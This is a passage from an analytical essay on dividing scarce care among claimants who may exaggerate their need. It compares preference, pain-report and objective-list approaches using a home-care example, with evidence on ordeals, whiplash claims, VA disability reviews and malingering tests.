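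Small food banks had reason to worry about competing with large ones, so the designers let them borrow shares and bid jointly. They also set up a committee to hear appeals for extra shares, but no food bank had used it by the time Prendergast wrote. He thinks the system works partly because food arrives constantly and food banks last for decades, so a food bank that loses a bid today can wait for another truck. Someone in severe pain may be unable to wait, and may be too exhausted to budget well.

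Shares also help most when people want different things. If only hours of home care were for sale, Ana, Ben and Cleo would each get 4 hours with equal shares. With shares in the proportions 4, 1 and 1, they would get 8, 2 and 2 hours, but a planner who knew those proportions would not need an auction.

### Queues, journeys and other ordeals

An ordeal is a burden, such as a long queue, that claimants must bear to get help and that benefits nobody directly. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) gave the classic argument for ordeals in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. If a transfer would bring one person 100 units of utility and another only 10, an ordeal that imposes a burden equal to 11 units will deter the second person and leave the first with a net gain of 89. The loss may be worthwhile if it lets the planner give more to people who really need help.

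In the home-care example, suppose everyone can have 2 hours without conditions, or 8 hours if they queue. Moving from 2 hours to 8 is worth 5.55 to Ana and 1.39 to Ben, so a queue that imposes a burden of 1.39 on each person who joins is just enough to keep Ben away. Ana still queues, and subtracting her burden from the total of 9.70 leaves 8.32, which is no better than splitting the hours equally with no queue. If the agency instead offers 6 hours with a queue and 3 without, the burden only needs to be 0.69, and the total rises to 8.67.

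These figures are based on the assumption that queuing is equally hard for everyone. Nichols and Zeckhauser want ordeals that are much harder on impostors than on the intended recipients, but many ordeals do the opposite. If Ana can barely stand, queuing may be harder for her than for Ben.

In *Self-Targeting* (2014), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested a mild ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages. The programme paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. In some villages, officials drew up a list of households that might qualify and visited them at home. In the others, households had to spend up to about half a day travelling to a registration site and waiting there. Both groups then faced the same test, which predicted a household's consumption from about 30 facts, such as its roof material and whether it owned a motorbike.

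Where people had to apply, the beneficiaries consumed 21% less per person, and the poorest households were twice as likely to receive money. But only about 60% of the very poor applied. Moving the registration site further away reduced applications, but the people who applied were no poorer on average.

In the researchers' model, most of the improvement comes from better-off households, who expected to fail the asset test and so didn't apply. The result therefore supports combining a small hurdle with an asset test. Without the test, better-off households would have had a good reason to spend half a day on an application worth $780. A longer wait might not deter them either. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues noted in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of the study, that an hour in a queue can reduce a poor person's welfare more than a rich person's, even if it costs the rich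 person more money.

Some people object even to ordeals that work. *Ethics of Economic Ordeals* discusses the argument that it is humiliating to make people do pointless work for benefits they are entitled to. A planner who counts only the hours lost would miss that harm.

### Demonstrations that cost something

An AI system can discourage exaggeration by learning from choices whose results matter to the people making them, because someone who fakes a preference then has to accept the results of the fake choice. Two theoretical papers from 2020 with the same title develop this idea. The earlier one, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), studied a robot that several people operate in turn before it acts on behalf of them all. Each person benefits from the options they choose while operating the robot.

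Lying is easy if the demonstrations have no such consequences. The researchers wrote a program that quickly finds a demonstration that shifts the robot's later behaviour in one person's favour. The person giving such a demonstration exaggerates through their actions, behaving as though they like or dislike something more than they do.

The later paper gives a threshold for how much the demonstration has to matter. Suppose that benefits are whole numbers up to M, and that people give the benefit of their own demonstration β times as much weight as the benefit of what the robot does afterwards. If β is greater than M, honesty is the best policy under any rule. For a single choice, this is because a false demonstration reduces the weighted benefit of the demonstration by at least β and can improve the robot's choice by at most M.

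A weaker incentive to be honest can still reduce lying. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, where each person's utilities add up to 1 and ties are broken at random. If the other two vote for a voter's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, which gives the voter an average utility of 1/3. Voting for the second choice makes it win, so lying benefits the voter whenever that choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible preferences. If voters also receive whatever they vote for, and that counts as much as the final result, lying benefits them for only a ninth of possible preferences.

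Like the budgets, demonstrations mostly reveal how one person's wants compare with each other. Ben might show that he wants evening visits more than morning ones, but his choices would not show how his need compares with Ana's. The earlier paper avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's benefits add up to the same total, which again leaves out Ana's greater need. The method also requires people to be well enough to demonstrate their preferences. The researchers tested it only on small artificial problems, so it is hard to say how it would work in a care agency.

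### Caps, with and without a point of satiation

People do not always want as much as they can get. A clinic that receives too many masks has to store them, and a client may find a carer intrusive after two hours. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, showed how a planner can use this. They assume that a claimant who needs an amount d and receives x gets a benefit of

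min(x, d) − α · max(x − d, 0)

where α is the cost to the claimant of each surplus unit. The benefit rises until the need is met and then falls.

The planner visits claimants one at a time and gives each what they ask for, up to a cap announced in advance. Someone who needs less than the cap gets the right amount by being honest, and would get an unwanted surplus by exaggerating. Someone who needs more gets the cap, and exaggerating would not get them more. Each claimant therefore does best by being honest, and the planner needs no payments or checks.

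Salamat and colleagues prove that a cap is the best honest rule for the first of two claimants when a surplus does that claimant little enough harm. In the proof, the planner maximizes a fairness score based on the share of each person's need that is met. When a surplus is very harmful, a rule that leaves a gap in the amounts on offer can sometimes score higher than any cap. In one example with α = 10, a rule with a gap scored 0.37 and the best cap scored 0.35.

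They also simulated what happens when a planner wrongly assumes that three strategic claimants are honest. The loss in the fairness score was greatest at intermediate levels of supply, averaging about 36 percentage points when supply was 40% of expected need. Exaggerating gains little when supplies are very short, because the planner holds down even large claims, or when they are plentiful, because people can get what they need by simply asking for it.

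Caps are hardest on the people with the greatest needs, even when everyone tells the truth. If Ana wanted exactly 8 hours of care and Ben and Cleo wanted exactly 2 each, a cap of 8 would satisfy everyone as long as 12 hours were available. With only 9 hours to share, a cap of 5 would use them all, but Ben and Cleo would still get 2 hours each, while Ana would get 3 fewer than she wanted.

In the original example, nobody ever has enough hours, so Ben would ask for as many as the cap allowed. The agency can instead cap the need weights that people report. With a cap of 4, Ben reports 4, and the weights become 4, 4 and 1. Ana and Ben each get 5.33 hours, and Cleo gets 1.33. Ben gets less than the 8 hours he got by reporting 10, but still much more than the 2 he would get by reporting honestly.

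The true total benefit depends on where the agency sets the limit and on who exaggerates. In each case below, Ana reports her true weight or the limit, whichever is lower.

| Highest weight allowed | All honest | Ben exaggerates | Ben and Cleo exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.70 | 6.51 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 8.66 | 8.32 |
| 2 | 9.36 | 8.72 | 8.32 |
| 1 | 8.32 | 8.32 | 8.32 |

A limit of 4 prevents much of the damage and does no harm when everyone is honest, but only because it happens to equal Ana's true weight, which the agency doesn't know. With a limit of 2, Ana would get 6 hours instead of 8 even if nobody lied. With a limit of 1, nobody can exaggerate, and the agency gives everyone 4 hours again.

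## Hedonic-state objectives and suffering that only the sufferer can observe

A hedonic-state objective gives the planner a factual basis for comparing people's welfare, which a preference-satisfaction objective lacks. No record of choices could show whether Ben wants an hour of care ten times as much as Cleo does. A hedonist can answer that how bad Ben's back feels at three in the morning is a fact, and it either feels worse than Cleo's or it doesn't. Hedonic states are objective in this sense, so if Ben reports agony when he has a mild ache, his report is false, whatever anyone believes about it.

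Hedonic states are also private, since only Ben feels his back. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) reflects this in its definition of pain, which it has revised for the first time since 1979. It defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. According to the notes to the definition, pain differs from nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, and can't be inferred from the activity of sensory neurons alone. Neither a clean X-ray nor a damaged disc therefore settles whether Ben is in pain.

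According to another note, when a person reports an experience as pain, others should respect that report. A doctor with one patient can follow this advice by taking the pain seriously and looking for a treatment. The advice is less helpful to a planner allocating 12 hours of care among three people who all report the worst pain imaginable.

### Pain scores in the home-care example

Suppose the agency stops asking how much people want care and instead asks them to rate their pain from 0 to 10, then uses the scores as need weights. If the honest scores are again 4, 1 and 1, the agency divides the hours as before, and Ben gains just as much by reporting 10. His actual pain now makes that report false, but the agency can't observe his pain.

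Even honest pain scores are an imperfect basis for deciding how much priority to give each person's care, because a carer may be able to do little for someone whose pain stays at 9 out of 10.

A hedonist also has a reason to want a longer scale. The pain of a kidney stone may be far more than ten times as bad as a stiff neck, and a scale that stops at 10 can't express that. But a longer scale lets a dishonest claimant ask for more. Here Ana and Cleo report honestly, and Ben reports the highest number the form allows:

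| Top of the scale | Ben's time | Ana's time | Cleo's time | True total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 h | 3 h 12 min | 48 min | 6.51 |
| 100 | 11 h 26 min | 27 min | 7 min | −2.86 |
| 1,000 | 11 h 56 min | 3 min | 43 sec | −14.11 |

The total can fall below zero because the logarithm of anything under an hour is negative. With no upper limit, Ben can get as close to all 12 hours as he likes. His own benefit hardly changes after the first row, since he already has most of the time, but the loss to Ana and Cleo keeps growing.

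A short scale has the same drawback as a cap on reported weights. If Ana's true weight were 100, she would be owed 11 hours and 46 minutes, but she would get only 10 hours if the form stopped at 10.

### A happiness index as a policy goal

In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, the economists Frey and Gallus (2013) raise a similar worry about whole countries, arguing that a national happiness index stops being trustworthy once a government makes it the goal of policy. They still think happiness surveys work well for research, because people who report being satisfied with their lives also smile more, live longer and are less likely to kill themselves, and because random influences such as the weather cancel out in a large sample.

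One of Frey and Gallus's reasons is that respondents may misreport their happiness for political reasons. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government may claim to be less happy than she is, to show her disapproval, while a right-wing voter may claim to be happier. Nobody can observe how happy they really are, so they risk nothing by lying except perhaps a bad conscience, which Frey and Gallus doubt would bother most people much. They don't predict which way the index will move, since that depends on how many people misreport in each direction and by how much.

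The premise that respondents lose little by lying seems right, but their motive to lie is weaker than it first appears. In a survey of 10,000 people, a respondent who answers 0 instead of 7 lowers the national average by 0.0007 points. She can't expect this to change any policy, and she has no particular reason to think a change would help her. The remaining motive is the satisfaction of sending a message, which may be enough for some people, as it is for some voters. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how many respondents lie for this reason. Opposing messages can also cancel out in the average, although they would still make the government's supporters look happier than its opponents when there was no real difference.

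An individual applicant, by contrast, can gain a lot from a false report. Ben's false 10 raises his share from 2 hours to 8. Every claimant has a reason to err in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. The argument is therefore stronger for a benefits office than for the national survey that Frey and Gallus had in mind.

There is also some evidence on conscience. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of people admitted to feigning symptoms, often minor ones such as headaches or fevers. In another survey, sick leave was the most common motive, followed by social security benefits. A third is a large share, but it also suggests that many others either never feign symptoms or won't admit to it, so conscience may count for more than Frey and Gallus allow.

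Frey and Gallus's other reason is that the government has its own interest in the score. It could leave prisoners out of the sample, follow up only with non-respondents who are likely to be happy, discard miserable answers as insincere or switch to an index that gives better results. A smaller planner, such as a care agency judged on its clients' average pain, could do much the same by losing touch with the clients in the most pain. Frey and Gallus recommend using many indicators, including less subjective ones such as unemployment, because a government finds it harder to manipulate all of them at once.

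### Whiplash claims before and after payment for pain ended

Whiplash is a neck injury caused by a sudden jolt, usually in a car crash, and doctors often can't see it on a scan. People injured on the roads of Saskatchewan, Canada, could receive compensation for pain and suffering until 1 January 1995, when the province moved to a no-fault system that ended those payments and most lawsuits. Cassidy, Carroll and colleagues (2000), in *Effect of eliminating compensation for pain and suffering*, followed 7,462 people who claimed for whiplash between July 1994 and December 1995.

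| | Last six months with payment for pain | First six months without | Second six months without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiplash claims per 100,000 people | 417 | 302 | 296 |
| Median days from injury to closed claim | 433 | 194 | 203 |

Claims fell by 43% among men and 15% among women. *The epidemiology of neck pain* (Côté, Cassidy and Carroll, 2003), a later summary, reports that 57% of claimants under the old system were still receiving compensation one year after the injury, compared with 28% under the new one.

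The study can't show how much exaggeration there was under the old system, because these large changes could have other causes. Someone with an equally sore neck might not have bothered to claim once there was less to gain. Ending most lawsuits would also close claims sooner, because fewer people would have to wait for a settlement. And some people may really have recovered faster without months of legal argument about how much they hurt.

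The fall in the number of claims does not easily explain why claims closed faster. If the people who stopped claiming had the mildest injuries, the remaining claimants would have been worse hurt on average, and their claims should have taken longer to close. The remaining claims would close sooner, as they did, if the people who stopped claiming were exaggerators who would have kept their claims open as long as they could. Either faster settlement or faster healing would also make claims close sooner.

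Côté and colleagues argue that a closed claim is a rough sign of recovery, which matters a great deal here, since people who had closed their claims reported less neck pain, better physical functioning and fewer symptoms of depression than those who hadn't. *Association between neck pain intensity, physical functioning, depressive symptomatology and time-to-claim-closure*, an analysis of 5,398 of the claimants, found that under the old system a 10-point increase in pain lowered the rate of claim closure by 13–24%. This evidence is useful, but the claimants rated their own pain, and a person who was exaggerating to an insurer might well have exaggerated to the researchers too.

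The insurer also helped to fund the research. In a critique, the chiropractic publisher MPA Media pointed out that an insurer that controls when claims close can shorten them without making anyone better. A comparison from New South Wales, Australia, would be no easier to interpret, because the government there ended payment for pain and suffering after whiplash in the same reform that introduced treatment guidelines and earlier access to care.

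Later researchers have not settled the matter. *Predictors of time to claim closure following a non-catastrophic injury* lists three explanations for why people who claim compensation recover worse than people who don't: they may have been less healthy to begin with, they may have a financial reason not to get better, or the assessments and disputes may wear them down. *Associations between compensable injury, perceived fault and pain and disability* reports that claimants often do worse even after accounting for the type of injury, and puts the share of injury claimants who exaggerate at up to 30%. Even if that figure is right, the other explanations could also be true.

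### Painful scars and painful joints

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates veterans for scars that hurt. Its procedures generally require a physical finding, such as tenderness during an examination, to support the veteran's report of pain. In October 2026 the department's inspector general published a review of these decisions. Staff made at least one error in an estimated 17,900 cases, about 38% of the total, between June 2024 and May 2025 (Barrett, 2026, *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment*). Bureaucracy Times' *VA Watchdog Finds $5.6 Million in Disability Overpayments* (2026) reports that staff lacked the required objective evidence in roughly 7,400 of the decisions and misused multiple diagnostic codes for painful scars in another 5,500. The inspector general estimated that at least 920 decisions led to overpayments, worth about $5.6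 million.

The VA replied that the inspector general had examined only 130 decisions and found overpayments in seven. The objection has some force, because although the rate in the sample was about 5%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, assuming the cases were a simple random sample. However, the inspector general had allowed for this by giving the $5.6 million as a lower bound. The small sample is a better reason to distrust any exact figure than to think the problem is trivial.

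The staff made the errors, many of them because the medical form did not clearly distinguish a complaint of pain from objective evidence of it. None of this shows that veterans exaggerated. A scar can hurt even if the examiner never recorded any tenderness. And recorded tenderness would not prove that a scar hurts, because an examiner usually finds it by pressing the scar and watching for a reaction, which a veteran can fake. A reaction is harder to fake than a tick on a form, but verification requires evidence that the claimant doesn't control.

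In September 2025 the VA proposed adding the requirement to its rating rules. VA Claims Insider, which advises veterans on claims, quotes the proposed note as requiring that pain be "confirmed by objective evidence upon evaluation or demonstration."

An earlier review of painful joints by the VA's inspector general (VA OIG 2026) found underpayments instead. Some staff interviewed for the review did not know whether a veteran's own account carried as much weight as a medical finding. VA OIG estimated that staff had wrongly evaluated about half of the joint disabilities they had rated too mild for payment, and that this had cost veterans at least $45 million, eight times the estimated overpayment for scars. The VA reported in March 2026 that it had corrected all the errors the review identified. The two reviews covered different conditions under different rules, so the totals don't show that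 one kind of mistake is generally more common. But the joint review shows that an agency can underpay people because its staff don't know how much weight to give reports of pain.

### Tests for exaggerated symptoms

Psychologists have developed tests to detect exaggeration. Symptom validity tests check for implausible complaints, while performance validity tests use tasks that look difficult but that even people with real impairments can usually do. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* (2026) describes several ways to fail a performance test. The most telling is scoring below chance. On 50 two-choice questions, someone who remembered nothing and guessed would get about 25 right, and would get 15 or fewer only about once in 300 attempts. A person who scores 12 has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

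Few exaggerators are that careless, so testers also count scores that are merely suspiciously low. Some testers interpret these scores as a lack of effort, but critics dispute the term because faking a bad performance can take much effort. Performance tests also check memory and thinking, and a claimant might exaggerate her forgetfulness while reporting her pain accurately, or the reverse.

Testers commonly try to set the threshold so that no more than about 10% of honest people fail. Whether that is good enough depends on how many claimants are exaggerating. Suppose a test flags 10% of honest claimants and 70% of exaggerators, and an agency gives it to 1,000 people:

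| Claimants who exaggerate | Exaggerators flagged | Honest people flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 73% |
| 30% | 210 | 70 | 25% |
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 12.5% |

The same test result is weak evidence that a patient is exaggerating in an ordinary clinic, but fairly strong evidence where half the claimants exaggerate. The agency therefore needs to know the true rate of exaggeration, and published estimates vary widely. The paper on feigned COVID-19 symptoms gives rates from about 5% in clinics to over 50% in forensic settings, where people have a legal case at stake. *Diagnosis of Pain Deception Using Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2*, which reports on a machine-learning test, cites one estimate of 1.25% to 10.4% among chronic-pain patients and another of 20% to 40%.

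Some of this variation is probably real, since people have more to gain in some places than in others. But researchers who estimate the rate by counting failed tests also count the honest people who fail. If all 1,000 claimants in the example were honest, 100 of them would still fail, and these researchers would report that 10% exaggerate.

A systematic review of 44 studies, covering 9,794 people sent for independent medical examinations, put the rate of exaggeration between 17% and 67%. *The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain*, a reply from December 2025, calls that conclusion misleading. The review pooled 11 studies of chronic pain with 31 of brain injury. Almost all the pain patients had spinal pain after an injury, and someone had already selected them for long, expensive psychological testing. If doctors refer the patients they already doubt, the failure rate among those patients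 is weak evidence about other people with chronic pain.

Researchers can't easily resolve such disputes because they have no independent record of how much pain anyone was in, so they often have to compare one imperfect measure with another. For example, in *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain*, Smith, Monaci and van den Broek (2025) gave 75 patients a newer questionnaire designed to detect noncredible complaints, then compared the results with an established validity test and the patients' own pain ratings. Agreement between such measures is some evidence that they work, but it would also occur if they had the same flaws, for instance if both flagged patients who were anxious or exhausted.

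Even with a perfect test for dishonesty, the planner might still not know how much a person is suffering. Suppose a woman whose pain is a 7 reports a 10 because she expects the agency to discount her report. The planner would learn that she exaggerated, but not that her pain is a 7.

### Faces and brain scans

People tend to overestimate how much a face reveals about pain. In a 2014 experiment by Marian Bartlett and colleagues, volunteers watched videos of people who either had an arm in ice water or were pretending to be in pain. Untrained viewers did no better than chance, and training raised their accuracy only to 55%. A computer system that tracked facial movements reached 85%, partly because the fakers opened their mouths too regularly, but it still misjudged about one video in seven. The fakers were in no pain, whereas a claimant who feels pain of 4 out of 10 and acts as if it were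 10 has real pain to draw on and would presumably be harder to catch.

Brain imaging has produced better results in the laboratory. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues identified a pattern of brain activity that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth, correctly classifying at least 94% of the cases of each. The pattern was less accurate at distinguishing physical pain from the distress of seeing a photograph of a former partner who had ended the relationship. It correctly identified 85% of the cases of physical pain but misclassified 27% of the cases of distress as physical pain.

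For a hedonist, the heartbreak also matters. Ana's dread of an evening alone is suffering, and a detector that responds only to burns and broken bones would miss it. A detector that responded to every kind of distress would be closer to what the planner needs, but researchers could calibrate dread against backache only by asking people.

Chronic pain is harder to detect with a brain scan than the pain of a hot probe on the arm. It may change too slowly for an ordinary scan to pick up, and the brain activity that accompanies it varies from person to person and overlaps with that of depression and anxiety. Some of the same regions respond to striking but painless stimuli. In 2015 an American trial court nevertheless admitted a brain scan as evidence of pain. The pain profession considers scans too unreliable to support or contradict a person's account of chronic pain, and holds that they should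 add to what patients report without replacing it.

Part of this caution comes from current error rates, which could improve. But some would remain even with a much better scanner, because researchers learn which brain patterns indicate pain by scanning people and asking them whether it hurts. If those people answer honestly, perhaps because they are paid volunteers with nothing to gain by lying, their answers could in principle help to check a claimant who does have something to gain. That would be a real improvement over taking Ben's word for it, but it would still depend on other people's reports and on the assumption that Ben's brain works like theirs.

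### AI systems that report suffering

An AI system can also report that it is suffering, and its reports are harder to interpret than a person's. The system gives up nothing by making them, and a language model can produce a complaint of agony or a denial of all feeling with equal ease, depending on how its developers trained it. A false report might not be exaggeration, since the system may have no knowledge of its own states. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour. Three Claude models explored four virtual rooms containing messages on topics the model had said it liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. In one version, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the critical room cost 2. In another, entering the critical room earned 20 coins and entering the favourite room earned 2.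 The models' stated preferences correlated reliably with where they went, though more closely for some models than for others. But their answers to a questionnaire about well-being shifted with changes to the prompt that left its meaning the same. Coins in a game are also a weak incentive, and the training that shapes a model's words can shape its choices too. Tagliabue and Dung were measuring preferences, which they assume go along with welfare, and they remain uncertain whether their methods measure a model's welfare at all.

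## Objective lists and need judged by condition

An objective-list planner relies less on what Ben says about his back. If the list includes being clean, dressed and fed, a nurse can visit and see how he manages. This seems to guard well against exaggeration, though the best-known philosophical argument for judging claims this way is not about dishonesty.

### The man who wants a monument

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it rests only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. His main example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The argument goes roughly like this:

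1. To settle competing claims, a planner needs some standard for comparing what different people gain and lose.
2. If the standard counted only preferences, two interests that a person ranked equally would support equally strong claims to help.
3. The man ranks his monument at least as high as a decent diet.
4. His claim to help with the monument is still weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat, even if both would cost other people the same.
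5. The standard must therefore take account of what the interest is, as well as how much the person cares about it.

Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with his monument, but denies that it is as strong as a claim to food. He calls the strength of such claims their urgency. Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, reads him as meaning that other people have a duty to help with an urgent interest, whereas helping with a less urgent one would be a kindness.

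The argument depends mainly on its fourth premise, which is an intuition. Thomas Nagel had a similar intuition that anyone has a reason to want a stranger's headache to stop, but hardly anyone has a reason to care whether the stranger gets to climb Kilimanjaro, however badly the stranger wants to. A committed preference theorist can reject both examples. If the monument matters more to the man than his dinner, someone who cares about him should arguably care about it too. Scanlon concedes that the reasons for using objective standards seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning easily becomes circular because a planner who says that food comes first because it is more urgent still has to explain what makes it more urgent.

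Scanlon rejects one possible explanation, that people choose their monuments but not their hunger. He thinks a claim to help with an activity is equally strong whether the person decided to take it up or drifted into it through chance encounters. He gives weight instead to the fact that the interest could have arisen by choice, because this shows that the person might never have had it. He considers such an interest peripheral from other people's point of view, even if it is central to the person's life.

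Religion is an awkward case for this explanation. Many people have no religion, yet most of us think that religious claims, at least claims to be left alone, are urgent. Scanlon suggests that religion "or something like it" has a central place in anyone's life. The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked how that something must resemble religion. If it only has to matter as much to the person, the standard again depends on preferences. If it has to resemble religion in some other way, Cohen could not see what in every normal life would qualify.

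The objection seems right about religion, but it barely weakens the claim about food, because everyone has to eat. It also suggests that an objective list is most defensible when it covers needs that people share whatever they believe, such as washing and dressing.

The man in Scanlon's example really would go hungry for his monument, and Scanlon's argument would be just as strong if nobody ever lied. Objective lists' resistance to exaggeration is a further reason to favor them, and it needs a separate argument.

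### What Ben can no longer change by writing a bigger number

Suppose the agency stops asking clients for need weights and sends a nurse to watch each of them wash and dress. Someone who can do neither alone gets a weight of 4, and someone who can do both gets a weight of 1. The agency still divides the hours in proportion to the weights. Ana gets a 4 and the others get a 1 each, which restores the split of 8, 2 and 2 hours and the total benefit of 9.70. Clients' claims no longer affect the weights, so Ben gets 2 hours whether he reports a need of 10 or 10,000. Unlike a strategyproof planner that has only clients' reports, the agency can give Ana more hours for greater need, because the nurse has observed that need.

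The result is only as good as the assessment, and some errors matter much more than others:

| What happens | Assessed weights (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Hours | True total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse is accurate | 4, 1, 1 | 8, 2, 2 | 9.70 |
| Ana has an unusually good morning | 2, 1, 1 | 6, 3, 3 | 9.36 |
| Ben pretends he can't wash or dress | 4, 4, 1 | 5.33, 5.33, 1.33 | 8.66 |
| The nurse misses Ana's difficulties altogether | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 8.32 |
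| The nurse mixes up Ana's and Ben's files | 1, 4, 1 | 2, 8, 2 | 5.55 |

A single misleading morning does little harm. The mix-up does more damage than the three clients' lies, under which the total never fell below 5.99, and it happens without any dishonesty.

The argument also depends on what is on the list. Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law*, defends a list that includes knowledge of ourselves and the world, the accomplishment of worthwhile goals, and deep and meaningful relationships. A nurse can't observe any of these by watching someone put on a shirt. Relationships are especially difficult to assess. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, discusses a person who is happy only because he doesn't know that the people he takes for devoted friends are deceiving him. If real friendship is on the list, he is badly off, but he can't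 report the problem and an assessor would probably miss it too. Ben could falsely tell the assessor that he has no close friends, and probably no one would contradict him. A planner who uses a list like this is about as exposed to exaggeration as a hedonist planner.

### How to cheat an assessment

Even when the list contains only things a nurse can observe, claimants can try to change what the nurse observes, how the nurse interprets it, or what counts.

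The obvious method is to feign a condition. Ben can fumble with his buttons until the nurse gives him a 4. He then gets 5 hours and 20 minutes, the same as under a cap of 4 on reported weights, and his benefit rises by 0.98 instead of 1.39. He may have to keep up the act at every visit, and someone could see him in public with his coat neatly buttoned. Feigning therefore gains him less and takes more effort than writing down a number, but some people would still do it for an extra 3 hours and 20 minutes of care a week.

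Hiding resources may be easier than faking difficulty with a task. Many assessments consider what help a person already has, so Ben has a reason not to mention his daughter's morning visits, and to ask her to stay away on the day of the assessment. He might also move his savings into her account. A nurse who suspects he fumbled a button on purpose can ask him to try again, but she won't think to ask about a daughter she has never heard of.

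A claimant can also let a condition get worse, or leave it untreated. Suppose physiotherapy would teach Ana to dress herself, which would lower her weight from 4 to 2 and her share from 8 hours to 6. The agency wants her to recover, since health is on its list, but she loses two hours of care under its formula if she does. If she skips the physiotherapy to keep her hours, she hasn't exaggerated anything. The nurse sees her true condition, so no test for lying would find a problem. Few people would stay unable to dress themselves for two hours of care, but the temptation grows when the treatment is unpleasant and the help is valuable. Organ allocation and poverty programmes, where the stakes are much higher, provide some evidence about how claimants and officials respond.

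Scanlon and Cohen would treat such a person differently. Scanlon holds that the origin of an interest doesn't affect the claim it supports. A planner might reasonably take the same view of a disability and help Ana according to her condition, however it came about. Cohen thought origins mattered, and imagined two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now get rid of. One took it up knowing what it would cost, and the other developed it without realizing. He thought justice required helping the second person, while helping the first was closer to charity.

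Cohen's view would let the agency cut the hours of someone who skipped treatment in order to keep those hours. But another client may have skipped treatment because he was depressed, or because nobody explained it properly. Cohen accepted that choices are more or less genuine, depending partly on how much the person knew. To apply his distinction, the agency would have to find out why each client skipped treatment, mostly by asking them. Clients who understood the rule would know which answer to give. Making the rule fairer in this way would therefore require the agency to rely on testimony again.

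Claimants can also influence the assessor, sometimes with a bribe but more often by telling a sad story or choosing their doctor. A family doctor who has known Ben for twenty years, or one who doesn't want to lose a patient, may overstate his need slightly. Replacing the doctor with an AI system wouldn't necessarily help. The models in Lukk's experiment responded strongly to unproven explanations, so if the nurse's notes include Ben's story, a model that reads them may respond to the story as well as to the buttons.

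Finally, claimants can lobby over what the list contains and how much each item counts. Suppose Ben and Cleo live alone, Ana lives with her sister, and the clients who live alone persuade the agency to add a point for isolation. The weights become 4, 2 and 2, and the hours become 6, 3 and 3. Nobody has misreported their condition. If isolation increases people's need for care, the change improves the list. If it doesn't, the total benefit falls from 9.70 to 9.36, and the nurse can't prevent the loss by assessing clients accurately, because the error is in the list.

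One client among thousands gains little from such a campaign and will probably leave it to others, but organised groups have more reason to take part. There is also plenty to argue about, as the dispute over religion shows. Building a monument is one man's peculiar project when described narrowly, but it starts to look central to anyone's existence when described as spiritual life. Whoever decides how broadly to describe the items therefore has considerable influence over who gets help.

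Even laws that look technical contain lists of this kind. Lewinsohn-Zamir points out that bankruptcy law protects some kinds of property from creditors, and defends this by arguing that certain possessions matter more to welfare than others. Every item on the list helps the debtors who own it at their creditors' expense, so both sides have a reason to argue over it.

### Whether ease of checking can support a theory of welfare

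A measure of welfare has to track something that matters, and being easy to check is not enough. Height can be measured in seconds, and people cannot change the result by exaggerating, but an agency would have no good reason to give more care to taller people. A theory of welfare has to say what matters before anyone compares how easily different measures can be checked.

Lewinsohn-Zamir argues that a preference standard is no easier to apply than an objective one and is often harder. This is a useful answer to economists who favour preferences because they seem practical, but it gives no reason to think that objective theories are true. For that, Lewinsohn-Zamir relies on cases such as Herman Melville's Bartleby, a clerk who "would prefer not to" do his work and finally starves in prison because he prefers not to eat. Bartleby dies because he gets what he prefers, and the case would be just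 as strong if preferences were easy to measure.

Scanlon's later lecture suggests a more limited role for ease of checking. He separates how well a person's life is going from what that person can claim from others. John Rawls's primary goods, which include income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect, concern the second, as do Sen's capabilities. Two people could score the same on either measure while one had a much happier and more successful life. According to Scanlon, this is because the measures cover only what basic institutions have a responsibility to provide. If he is right, a nurse's ability to check whether Ana is dressed is no reason to believe that being dressed makes her life better, but it may be a reason for an agency to promise help with dressing rather than with being happy.

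Rawls gave the best-known argument for standards that everyone can apply. Citizens disagree deeply about what makes a life good, so their institutions need a measure that they can all accept. Primary goods are useful to people with very different plans, and it is much easier to compare people's incomes and legal rights than their fulfillment. Rawls also thought that citizens should take responsibility for their own tastes and adjust their plans to the share they can fairly expect. A public standard allows Ana to confirm that she has received her due and Ben to confirm that she hasn't received more.

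Public standards can miss a lot, however. An index of primary goods is the hardest measure to cheat here, but it doesn't measure the need that the agency exists to meet. If Ana, Ben and Cleo have the same income and the same rights, they score the same on the index, and the agency would give them 4 hours each. The total would be 8.32, the same as when all three lied. Sen made much the same objection to primary goods, since people with different bodies need different amounts of the same goods.

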